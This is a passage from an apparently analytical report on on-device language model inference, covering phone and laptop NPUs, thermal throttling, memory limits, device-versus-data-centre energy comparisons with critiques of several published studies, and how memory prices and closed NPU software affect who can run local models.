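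Gemini Nano v3, the model built into Google's Pixel phones, uses a related method in which it predicts several tokens ahead. According to Google's figures, the method made the model more than 50% faster on the Pixel 9 and saved 130 MB of memory (ケータイ Watch, *Pixel 9/10のAI処理が50％高速化、130MBのメモリー節約と電池持ちを改善するグーグル「Gemini Nano v3」新技術とは*, 2026).

Diffusion language models write a whole block of text at once. They start with, say, 32 blank positions, predict all of them together, keep the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeat. Each pass therefore multiplies matrices by matrices, which suits an NPU. Wang, Sun and Ren (2026), in *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU*, ran LLaDA 8B this way on three phones. One pass over 32 tokens took 0.48 seconds on the NPU and 4.2 seconds on the CPU. With further software changes, their system was 17 to 42 times as fast as a CPU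 version that reused its cache, and up to 3.9 times as fast as an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

LLaDA's speed advantage over Llama clearly depends on which software runs the ordinary, non-diffusion model. On a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, LLaDA took 16.1 seconds to write 128 tokens, or about 8 per second. Cai and colleagues measured about 13 per second for Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model, on another phone with that chip, though their figure leaves out the time to read the prompt. On the older Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, LLaDA was slower than Llama even in its developers' own test. LLaDA was more accurate than Llama on mathematics and science questions but less accurate on common-sense ones.

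### Software obstacles

Most app developers never get as far as using these methods. Each chip maker has its own NPU toolkit, which Parikh and colleagues call a long-standing obstacle, and LiteRT is meant to hide these differences. Duration's *Generating images with a 2025 Android* (2026) describes the difficulties developers had moving an image model to a Samsung Galaxy S25+. One image took 8 to 9 minutes on the CPU, although they had already got a 2020 iPhone to generate one in little more than two. The GPU version kept crashing. The NPU version produced images after they dealt with number overflows and incompatible toolkit versions, but they gave up on making a finished app and started the program from a computer over a cable.

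Errors can be hard to notice. When Cai and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 mini on the NPU, llama.cpp read from the wrong part of memory, which made the models' predictions useless. The same model files worked normally on the CPU and GPU.

Models also take time to start. Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), a blog by an engineer who works on models for phones, says preparing a large model for Apple's NPU on the phone itself can take over a minute. Even a prepared model starts more slowly on an NPU than on a CPU. In *Phase Matters*, the NPU took 536 milliseconds to get ready and the CPU took 84. At the speeds measured in that paper, the NPU would just make up the difference over a 100-token prompt and an 80-token answer.

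Default settings waste energy too. Cai and colleagues changed how often the CPU checks whether the NPU has finished, how long the NPU waits before going to sleep, and the CPU's clock speed. They estimate that these changes would cut GENIE's energy use by 53% in both stages but slow decode by 14%. GENIE would still use more energy per token in decode than the CPU did on the OnePlus 15, and a lower clock speed can also roughly halve the CPU's energy use.

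### Heat

Cai and colleagues cooled each phone before testing it, so their speeds are those of a cool phone. In longer use, a phone lowers its clock speeds to avoid overheating. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, asked Qwen2.5 1.5B for the same long essay 20 times in a row, with a one-second pause between runs. Both phones used their GPUs:

| | Fastest run (tokens per second) | Speed after warming up |
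|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 |

The iPhone lost nearly 40% of its speed within the first four runs. The Samsung slowed less, partly because its test used settings that limited heat, including a blank screen and small prompt chunks. With those settings, it took 91 seconds to read a 258-token prompt. A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 GPU held a steady 132 tokens per second on battery power, but used 34 watts. The iPhone wrote 20 essays in about 11 minutes and used 5% of its battery, so continuous writing would empty it in under four hours.

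Throttling should slow prefill more than decode, because lower clock speeds slow arithmetic more than memory. *ThermE* (2026) ran Qwen3 8B on a small-device chip at 48°C for two and a half hours. After long throttling, the first token took 2.43 times as long, but later tokens took only 1.11 times as long. On the iPhone, the wait for the first token doubled and decode slowed by a factor of 1.7. This large a slowdown in decode suggests that memory was not the only limit, or that the phone slowed its memory too.

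Short pauses do little to offset the slowdown that occurs as a phone heats up. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) studied training, which is more demanding than inference, and found that a phone settled at about half its initial speed. Pausing for one or three seconds after each step shortened the next steps by only about half a second per second of pause, so the phone got less done per hour than it did without pauses. A phone that answers a few questions an hour will mostly run at the speed it reaches when cool, while one that runs an agent all day will stay warm and run more slowly.

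### What fits, and how fast?

A phone's memory has to hold the operating system and other apps as well as the model. According to Separate Concerns, an app on a phone with 8 GB can reliably use only about 2 GB; beyond that, the system may shut it down. At 4.5 bits per weight, 2 GB holds about 3 billion weights and a short text. *Gemma on Android* (Mayol, 2026) gives 6 GB as the minimum memory for Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.6 GB download, so developers do exceed this cautious limit.

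Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* allows far more memory. Its phone benchmark uses an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra, each with 12 GB of memory, and accepts any model that fits in 8 GB together with the cache for about 8,000 tokens. That leaves room for roughly 12 billion weights at 4.5 bits each, but few other apps could stay open. Phones may not gain memory soon, because it has become expensive. According to Separate Concerns, Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than the Pixel 10 Pro.

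The table shows how fast the OnePlus 15, which has 16 GB, wrote text with llama.cpp on its CPU in Cai and colleagues' tests. The last column multiplies the speed by the size of the weights:

| Model | Weights at 4.5 bits | Tokens per second | Weights read per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.7 GB | 72 | 50 GB |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.9 GB | 56 | 48 GB |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.8 GB | 31 | 55 GB |
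| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 2.1 GB | 25 | 54 GB |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 GB | 14 | 61 GB |

The last column varies little and is close to the 57 to 60 GB/s measured for the CPU of the slightly older Xiaomi 15. These models therefore already run near the decode ceiling, so a faster NPU would not make them generate text much faster, but it would help with long prompts. At the measured speeds, Qwen2.5 7B would take about 70 seconds to process 4,096 prompt tokens on the CPU and 3 seconds on the NPU with GENIE.

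Fourteen tokens per second is fast enough for a chat, but a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering would keep the user waiting about six minutes, and the phone would slow down as it warmed up.

Laptops have more memory and bandwidth than phones. Qwen3 30B leaves almost 7 GB free on the 24 GB M5. It uses about 3 billion weights per token, so it can generate at most about 90 tokens per second before counting the cache, compared with 17 for the 14-billion-weight model. The basic M5 supports at most 32 GB, so larger models need a more expensive machine. According to heise's *Apple provides more details on MLX*, a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max and 128 GB can run OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B.

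Mixtures of experts may also come to phones. Lilly (2026) reports in *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones* that Qualcomm's next NPU will have 50% more shared memory and support such models with 30 billion weights. At 4.5 bits per weight, the weights alone would take up 17 GB, more than the total memory of any phone tested here. At 3 bits, they would take up 11 GB and fit in a 16 GB phone, but leave little room for anything else.

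## Does running models on the device save energy?

Running a model on the device usually doesn't save energy if the same model could run on a busy server. A server reads the weights once for dozens of users, while a phone or laptop reads them all again for every token of one person's answer. A device can save energy when its small model replaces a much larger one in a data centre, but most of that saving comes from using a smaller model, which a server could run too.

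### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison between a device and a data centre should use the same model on both, or at least models that give equally good answers. It should count the energy used by the whole system, which includes the processor, memory and power supply on a device, and also the host computers, reserve machines and cooling in a data centre. The result should be in joules or watt-hours (1 Wh is 3,600 joules) rather than watts, because energy depends on running time as well as power. A chip that draws half the power of another but runs for four times as long uses twice the energy.

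Energy per token can also mislead. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer answer spreads the fixed energy of a request over more tokens. Suppose the prompt takes 20 joules and each token of the answer takes 0.4. A 100-token answer then takes 60 joules, or 0.6 per token, and a 1,000-token answer takes 420 joules, or 0.42 per token. The longer answer looks more efficient but uses seven times as much energy. Measuring energy per finished task avoids this problem.

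Several published comparisons fail these tests. In *GreenBench*, Kannan, Firke and colleagues (2026) ran five models on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip and concluded that it used 30 to 40 times less energy per token than data-centre GPUs. They measured under half a watt for the CPU and GPU, excluding memory, and assumed 10 watts for the whole laptop. For the data centre, they divided 400 watts by 100 tokens per second, which describes an H100 serving one user. Some of their laptop speeds are also impossible. Qwen 2.5 7B takes up 4.7 GB in their test, so the 97 tokens per second they report for short answers would require 455 GB/s of memory bandwidth, but the laptop's maximum is 273 GB/s.

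Another estimate for a similar Apple computer is four times as high. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates that a Mac mini with an M2 Pro draws about 40 watts and uses 2.7 joules per token when running a model with 11 billion weights. It also says that Apple's advantage over large Nvidia GPUs mostly disappears when the GPUs serve many users.

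*Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) compared two machines for home use and found that Apple's M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as Nvidia's RTX 5090. The Nvidia card was 1.7 times as fast, so it would have to draw about 39 times as much power for that figure to be right. Nvidia rates the card at 575 watts, which would put the Apple chip at about 15 watts. That is hard to believe for a chip working at full speed, because Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists an M3 Ultra computer at 9 watts when idle and up to 270 under load. The paper leaves out the energy data that could settle the question.

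One problem is that software power readings cover different components. Nvidia's tool reports the power of the whole graphics card, including its memory, and *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) calculates joules per token from that reading alone, which excludes the rest of the PC. Apple's tool can report the power of the CPU and GPU without the memory, which decode uses heavily.

A comparison that favours the cloud has similar faults. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) gives 1.6 Wh per question for three cloud models and 5.9 to 10.3 Wh for large open-weight models on a Mac Studio. It also gives energy per correct answer, a sensible measure on which the gap is wider. But the cloud and local models differ, the Mac's 140-watt power draw is an assumption, and the cloud figure comes from a general estimate of 2 Wh per 1,000 tokens, not a measurement of those services.

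### Energy per prompt in a data centre

The most complete cloud figure comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured power at the power supplies of the machines that serve the Gemini assistant. The median text prompt in May 2025 took 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules:

| | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs and other accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% |
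| Host processors and their memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |

The accelerators therefore account for little more than half of the full figure, which is 1.72 times theirs. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) cites a similar share, 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. When Google counted only the accelerators in its most efficient data centres, it got 0.10 Wh.

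Google's figure leaves out training, the user's own device and the network outside its data centres. Google also didn't publish the size of the models or the length of the prompts and answers. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the "median" in an unusual way, by ranking Gemini's models by average energy per prompt, finding the model that served the middle prompt, and using that model's average. They chose this measure because a few prompts take far more energy than the rest. It describes a typical request well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate the total if those heavy requests pull the mean well above the median.

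Figures for energy per prompt go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of changes to the models. Better use of the machines contributed a factor of 1.4.

Reasoning and agent work can take much more energy. Kannan and colleagues cite an outside estimate of over 33 Wh for a long prompt to a reasoning model, nearly 140 times Google's median. In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues measured eight H100 GPUs running the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5. The GPUs used 2.0 Wh per task on GAIA, a test for assistants that use tools, and 0.6 Wh per task on a test of work in a computer terminal. The terminal tasks averaged only two seconds, which is very short for an agent, so the figures may cover one step rather than a whole task.

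*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) profiled coding agents and mathematical reasoning on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. It concludes that energy use depends mainly on the growth of the text, the number of output tokens, batching and power limits, and that GPU readings alone are not enough to account for a full system's energy use.

### Energy per token on phones and laptops

The best measurements on phones come from Cai and colleagues, who read the main chip's energy counters with the screen off. On the OnePlus 15, the most efficient combination of program and processor used 0.066 joules per token for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5 7B. That is 0.05 to 0.06 joules per token for every billion weights, as expected if reading and multiplying the weights takes most of the energy.

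Energy use also depends on the phone. The Xiaomi 17 has the same chip as the OnePlus, but with the same program its CPU used about 20% more energy per token for Llama 3.2 1B. With llama.cpp on both phones, the Xiaomi used almost twice as much as the OnePlus. When the NPU ran the model, up to 30% of the energy went to the CPU, which kept checking whether the NPU had finished.

These counters cover the main chip but not the phone's DRAM, which is on separate chips. Ma and Patterson give 3 watts at 51 GB/s for low-power memory. At that rate, a rough estimate for reading the 4.3 GB of Qwen2.5 7B is 0.25 joules, compared with 0.4 for the main chip, so DRAM would account for nearly 40% of their combined energy.

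Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EnerInfer* that a whole phone drew at least 38% more power on average when a model on the phone polished a text than when a server did the job. The NPU and memory, which ran at their highest clock speeds by default, used most of the extra power. Lowering those speeds cut their combined power by 44%, and the model still generated more than 10 tokens per second, which is faster than people read. Tokens per joule of NPU and memory energy rose by 38%, and across all the tests the whole device's energy use fell by up to 11%. Local models could therefore use less energy than most current measurements suggest.

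Laptops generally use more energy per token than phones. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, a laptop with an RTX 4050 used about 0.26 joules per token to run Qwen2.5 1.5B, three times the lowest result for the OnePlus 15's chip.

### One answer on a phone and on a server

Take Qwen2.5 7B with a prompt of 256 tokens and an answer of the same length. The phone is a OnePlus 15 with 4-bit weights, and the server has an Nvidia B200 with 8-bit weights. The calculation assumes that:

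- the phone's chip uses 0.0069 joules per prompt token and 0.40 per answer token, as Cai and colleagues measured with Qualcomm's program on the NPU, and its DRAM adds 0.25 per answer token
- charging the phone loses 20% of the electricity
- the B200 draws 255 watts with one user and 883 with 64, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured with a similar model
- the B200 reaches only a quarter of its decode ceiling, and 40% of its peak arithmetic speed in prefill
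- host computers, reserve machines and cooling add 72%, as at Google
- the phone's radio draws 1 watt for 10 seconds when a server does the work.

| Energy in joules | Phone | Server, 64 users | Server, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, reading the prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Processor, writing the answer | 102 | 16 | 249 |
| Phone's DRAM | 65 | | |
| Host, reserve machines and cooling | | 13 | 181 |
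| Phone's radio | | 10 | 10 |
| Charging loss | 42 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 211 | about 43 | about 444 |

The busy server uses a fifth of the phone's energy, and the server with one user uses twice as much as the phone. Under these assumptions, the server becomes more efficient than the phone at three users. Most of the guesses could be far off without changing which device uses less energy. With 64 users, a server that reached only a tenth of its decode ceiling would need 84 joules, less than the 104 joules that the phone's main chip alone uses.

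The comparison also slightly favours the phone because it doesn't account for output quality. The 0.40 joule figure depends on using whole-number inputs, which made this model's perplexity about 20% worse than that of the best CPU version.

### What each side avoids

A server saves energy mainly by sharing the model's weights across a batch of queries. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from one query at a time to 64 on a B200 running Qwen3 8B raised the GPU's power 3.5-fold but cut the energy per query from 6,449 joules to 548. For gpt-oss 120B, a mixture-of-experts model, the energy per query fell about 20-fold. Batching also explains much of the disagreement between public benchmarks. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference between two published energy figures for Llama 3.1 70B, one measured with single prompts and the other with realistic batches.

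High-bandwidth memory also saves energy. By Ma and Patterson's figures, an HBM4 stack uses about 24 picojoules per byte delivered, compared with 59 for low-power DRAM.

Running a model on a device avoids the energy a data centre uses for cooling, reserve machines and host computers. At Google these make up 42% of the energy, with cooling and power conversion accounting for only 8% of the total. Avoiding them all would save far too little to make up for a tenfold gain from the data centre's batching. Running the model on the device also avoids sending data, but a few kilobytes of text take little energy to send. Video or continuous sound could take enough to change the comparison.

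The server's energy advantage shrinks when it has few users or when texts are so long that it reads more data from the KV cache than from the weights. Neither case helps phones much at present, because they have little memory for long texts. Very small tasks, such as transcribing speech or tidying a sentence, offer phones a better opportunity because a model with one billion weights is enough. By the rule above, the phone's main chip would need about 15 joules to run such a model for 256 tokens, so it makes little difference where the model runs.

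### The "Intelligence per Watt" study

Saad-Falcon and colleagues made the best-known case for moving work to local machines. They ran more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active weights, on about a million standalone questions. Half were real chat messages, most of the rest were reasoning problems, and the remainder came from two sets of exam questions. They measured accuracy and power on eight kinds of hardware, and defined intelligence per watt as average accuracy divided by average power.

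Local models could answer 88.7% of the questions. The best single model of 2025, gpt-oss 120B, answered 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best model of 2023. In a simulated day with 80 million questions, sending each one to the smallest adequate model used 80.4% less energy than sending them all to Qwen3 235B in the cloud. With a router (the program that picks the model) that was right 80% of the time, the saving was still 64.3%.

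The 88.7% figure includes every question that at least one of the models got right. Matching it in practice would require choosing the right model for each question in advance. Lucky guesses can also raise the figure. One of the exams offers ten choices per question, so if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time. A chat answer counted as a success if another model judged it at least as good as Qwen3 235B's. The 71.3% scored by gpt-oss 120B is a better guide, but that model needs more memory than most laptops have. The best model that fits on an ordinary 24 GB laptop, gpt-oss 20B, averaged 66.7%.

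Accuracy also varied by subject. Local models did well on creative writing and everyday advice, but accurately answered only about 60% of questions in architecture and engineering. The questions were all in English and did not include long conversations or documents.

A larger problem is that the energy measurements imply that Apple's M4 Max drew more power than Apple's listed maximum. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that, with the same model and one user, the B200 had 1.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule. Dividing their accuracy by their accuracy per watt gives an average power of 353 watts for the M4 Max and 253 for the B200, but Apple lists a maximum of 145 watts at the wall for a whole M4 Max computer. Apple tested a version with 32 GPU cores and the largest has 40, but the extra eight cores cannot explain the gap. If the Mac drew 145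 watts, it would have higher accuracy per watt than the B200, and the two would use about the same energy per answer.

The same correction changes the results for agents. Saad-Falcon and colleagues give the energy per task with MiniMax-M2.5 as:

| | Eight H100s | M4 Max, as reported | M4 Max, at 145 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 7.3 kJ | 15.7 kJ | 7.5 kJ |
| Terminal tasks | 2.3 kJ | 6.6 kJ | 3.2 kJ |

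The H100 figures leave out the energy used by host computers and cooling. Including it could put the Mac ahead on GAIA, though the Mac ran a more heavily quantized model.

The study's claim that local chips are less efficient may well be wrong when the local chip and the server each handle one user. But the server still uses far less energy per question when it batches them. The M4 Max took about 43 seconds per question with Qwen3 8B, which is 6,200 joules at 145 watts. The B200, handling 64 questions at once, used 548 joules per question, or about 940 with Google's overheads, which is less than a sixth as much.

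The savings from routing are not evidence that local hardware saves energy, because the simulation moved questions both from the cloud to a Mac and from a model with 235 billion weights to models with 4 to 20 billion. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models account for most of the saving. The simulation did not test a router that sends easy questions to the same small models on a busy server, which would save more energy by the figures above.

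The 80.4% saving is also suspiciously large. With perfect routing, 19.3% of the questions still went to the cloud. If those questions took as much energy as the average question, the other 80.7% used only 0.3% of the original total, so a cloud answer would take about 270 times as much energy as a local one. That doesn't fit the thousands of joules per answer that the study measured on the M4 Max. The saving for the imperfect router, 64.3%, is 80% of 80.4%, so the simulation seems to leave out the energy used by local attempts that fail before the question goes to the cloud.

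### Making the hardware and leaving it on

Energy per answer leaves out the energy used to make the chips, which companies usually report as carbon emissions. Elsworth and colleagues count 0.033 grams of carbon dioxide per median prompt, of which 0.010 grams, or 30%, comes mostly from making the hardware. The share is this high partly because Google subtracts its purchases of clean energy from the emissions of its electricity. If the electricity were counted at the average emissions of the grids Google uses, the share would be about 11%.

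A server spreads the emissions from its manufacture over many users. A phone that writes 50 answers a day, at 15 seconds each, uses its model less than 1% of the time. If people would have bought the phone anyway, only the extra silicon and memory for AI should count, and that may be small. The balance changes if local AI leads them to replace it sooner. Suppose making a phone emits 50 kg of carbon dioxide, a round number for illustration, and its owner replaces it after three years instead of four. This adds about 4.2 kg a year, more than most people would save by running a model locally. It equals the emissions from 350 median Gemini prompts a day by Google's accounting, or 120 with average grid emissions.

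A computer that stays on just to run a local model also uses energy between prompts. Apple lists 6 watts for an idle M4 Max Mac Studio. Over a day that adds up to 144 Wh, the energy of 600 median Gemini prompts.

### Growth in use

People may also ask for more answers if they become cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the growth in use outweighs the saving. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention it as a risk, especially for agents that run all the time, but do not try to measure it. Local models make rebound more likely in one respect, because each extra answer is nearly free once the user owns the hardware. An agent that kept a desktop computer at 100 watts all day would use 2.4 kWh, the same energy as 10,000 median prompts.

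Google's electricity use kept growing in 2024 while the energy per prompt fell steeply, so the efficiency gains were not enough to stop total use from rising. This does not prove a rebound, since Google also added new services and trained new models.

### How much of total demand could move?

In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures include web services, storage and all other computing as well as AI.

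Ordinary chat makes up a small part of that. If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day at Google's median of 0.24 Wh, the total would be 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of the 2024 figure. The mean per prompt is probably higher than the median, but even if it were five times as high, the share would be only about 1%.

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the computing equipment at xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, can draw 946 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours, enough for over 90 billion median Gemini prompts a day, or more than ten for every person on Earth. Companies build such sites largely for training, long reasoning and agents, and little of that work would fit on a phone.

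For the work that does fit, a simple condition shows when the total falls. Let C be the energy of the cloud answer that a local model replaces, D the energy of a local answer, and f the share of questions that the user has to send to the cloud after all. If cheap local answers multiply the number of questions by g, and the same number of questions still goes to the cloud, local inference saves energy only when

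$$g \times D + f \times C < C, \quad\text{or}\quad g < \frac{(1-f) \times C}{D}$$

If C is Google's 864 joules, D is the phone's 211 joules and one question in five goes back to the cloud, use could grow 3.3-fold before the saving disappeared. This assumes that the small model's answers are about as good and as long as Gemini's. If the provider would otherwise have run the same small model on a busy server, C is only 43 joules, and the phone uses more energy even if use doesn't grow.

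The formula also assumes that the data centre saves C when a device answers the question instead. An operator that keeps the same machines running saves much less, because idle chips still draw power, as the first TPU did. Operators save the full amount only if they switch machines off or build fewer of them. While demand for AI computing exceeds supply, they are more likely to use the freed capacity for something else.

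## Who gains access when models run on consumer chips?

People who can afford a machine with plenty of fast memory gain the most. They can run models about as capable as the best ones from roughly a year earlier, and no provider can cut off their access. Owners of cheap phones gain much less, and a shortage of memory chips is making even those phones scarcer.

Access depends on the price of a suitable device, its memory, software that can use its matrix unit, a good model with downloadable weights, and permission from governments and the companies that write the licences.

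### What a local model gives its user

Running a model locally saves most people little money, even though each query costs only the electricity it uses. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) puts the usual price of that card above $7,000, which would pay for a $20-a-month subscription for 29 years. Cloud prices per token for a given level of performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Avoiding fees matters more to people who already own the hardware, or who want to process a large archive or run an agent all day.

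A second benefit is privacy, because the prompt doesn't have to leave the device. But an assistant that searches the web or passes hard questions to a cloud model still sends data out, and Microsoft's trouble with Recall showed that data kept on a laptop can be exposed too. A local model also works without a connection, for example on a plane or during an outage at the provider.

Finally, nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. Companies that host models retire old versions, change how the models behave and close accounts, but a downloaded model stays the same for as long as its user has hardware and software that can run it. Not all on-device models work this way. Google chooses and updates the version of Gemini Nano that runs on a phone, so users get privacy and offline use but little control.

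Only open-weight models give users all of these benefits, and their licences differ. Epoch AI classifies OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 31B as open for restricted use.

### How far behind are the models that fit?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models for a single gaming card trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It first worked out the largest model that would fit, allowing for the weights, the KV cache and some working space. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB of memory. A cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB and the working space 2 GiB, which leaves about 21 GiB. At 0.54 bytes per weight, typical of 4-bit models, that is room for about 40 billion weights. Epoch AI then fitted one straight line to the top scores of models within the limit and another to the top scores overall, and measured the average distance between the lines in months:

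| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The best new model of July 2025, xAI's Grok 4, scored 87%.

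The estimate probably makes small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The lag is longest on LM Arena, where users write their own questions, which fits that warning. The scores also come from published tests, most of which don't use the 4-bit versions that would fit on the card. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens, which would need a 15 GiB cache and reduce the largest model that fits from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion.

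Private tests, whose questions developers can't train on, also suggest that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. If the same factor held for models on gaming cards, the lag would be one to two years.

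Epoch AI's data on gaming cards end in August 2025. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, which trailed closed ones by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Many of the open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights, so few people could run them at home. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* adds that the true gap is probably larger, since companies don't always release their best closed models.

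The same data give a rough update on the lag for home users. In February 2026 Alibaba released a Qwen 3.5 mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, which take up about 20 GB at 4.5 bits each. The version that Alibaba hosts scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025 scored 142 and its o3 of April 2025 scored 147, so the lag was about a year. A single model's score is very uncertain (Epoch AI's range for this one is 141 to 151), but these scores give no evidence that small models have caught up since 2025.

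On LM Arena, models that fit on a gaming card gained 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the leading models. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, by late 2027. Osman advocates local AI, but the forecast assumes a lag of about 18 months behind the large open models, which doesn't require faster progress than in the past.

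### Memory and prices

Data centres and consumer devices compete for memory from the same factories. A memory maker can use a silicon wafer for HBM or for the DRAM in phones and laptops, a trade-off that the market research firm IDC (2025) called a "zero-sum game". The three largest makers have moved capacity to HBM, which earns them more.

By December 2026, supply agreements and advance orders for AI took up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash memory. That figure comes from an IDC forecast reported by Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The forecast is bleak for buyers (the prices for 2025 and 2026 and some of the totals follow from IDC's growth rates):

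| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | 180 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

On these figures, the whole decline is in phones under $200. Shipments of phones that cost $200 or more would rise slightly, from about 737 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027. Some of the phones that drop out of the cheaper group will still be on sale, but for more than $200. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average price rises when cheap models disappear, even if no price changes, so the rise in the average overstates the increase for a given phone. IDC expects each major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30%.

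Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up so much of their cost. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) cites an estimate by research firm Omdia that memory was 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026. Popal and Jeronimo (2026) of IDC expected phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, to become permanently unprofitable. They also expected sales to fall most steeply in the Middle East and Africa.

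IDC has so far revised these forecasts for the worse. In February it expected the average phone price to rise 14% in 2026 and memory prices to settle by mid-2027. In December it expected a 28.7% rise, with memory prices easing only in the second half of 2028.

Very few phones under $200 could run a useful language model anyway, but their buyers lose a cheap way to reach any AI, including chatbots in the cloud. On more expensive devices, high memory prices limit local models directly because manufacturers respond by installing less memory, as Google and Microsoft have done in some recent products.

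Gaming cards have become much more expensive too. In its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500, about a third of its price in October 2026. The cheapest one in Germany cost over €5,200 in September, 2.5 times Nvidia's list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices overall rose 35% in three months. The lag in months can therefore stay the same while fewer people can afford the hardware. A laptop with 24 GB of memory is more affordable and can run a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, but more slowly.

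### Closed NPUs and an open one

Many people already own an NPU that the programs they choose can't use well. Wang and colleagues, who ran a diffusion model on phone NPUs, describe two obstacles for programmers besides the limits of Qualcomm's closed library. The matrix unit requires the data within each tile to be in a particular order, so software has to rearrange data prepared for the CPU. The NPU can also access only a limited range of memory addresses, so registering data for it takes time and can fail when memory is short. Wang and colleagues add that phone NPUs are often idle while ordinary language models run.

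A large company can get documentation and help from the chip maker, but a volunteer project has to work out by experiment how to use each maker's hardware, and usually falls back on the CPU or GPU. Closed software therefore favours the phone maker's own features over models that users pick.

In October 2025, Google offered chip makers an alternative, an open design with open software. Rutledge (2025), in *Coral NPU*, blames proprietary compilers and incompatible designs for the difficulty of programming small devices. Google's design, like Qualcomm's Hexagon, combines a small control processor with vector and matrix units, though the matrix unit was unfinished when Google announced the design. Programmers can write for the processor in C, and the vector unit follows RISC-V, a public instruction standard. Open compilers translate models from common tools such as PyTorch, so a developer can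 follow every step from the model to the machine instructions.

Coral NPU is far too small to replace the NPU in a phone. Google intends it for watches, earphones and glasses, and says it runs at about 512 billion operations per second, roughly a ninetieth of the rating of a recent laptop NPU. Google says it uses only a few milliwatts. At 5 milliwatts and full speed, each operation would take 0.01 picojoules, a fifteenth of Horowitz's figure for 45-nanometre chips. Newer manufacturing explains some of the difference, but the power figure may well be for a lighter load.

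Synaptics, which makes chips for household and industrial devices, was the first company to use the design in a product. Phone makers have less reason to follow, because they sell their NPUs partly on features that rivals can't copy. Google also lets chip makers modify the design, and if each changes it differently, developers could face the same incompatibility as before.

### Training stays with the owners of large clusters

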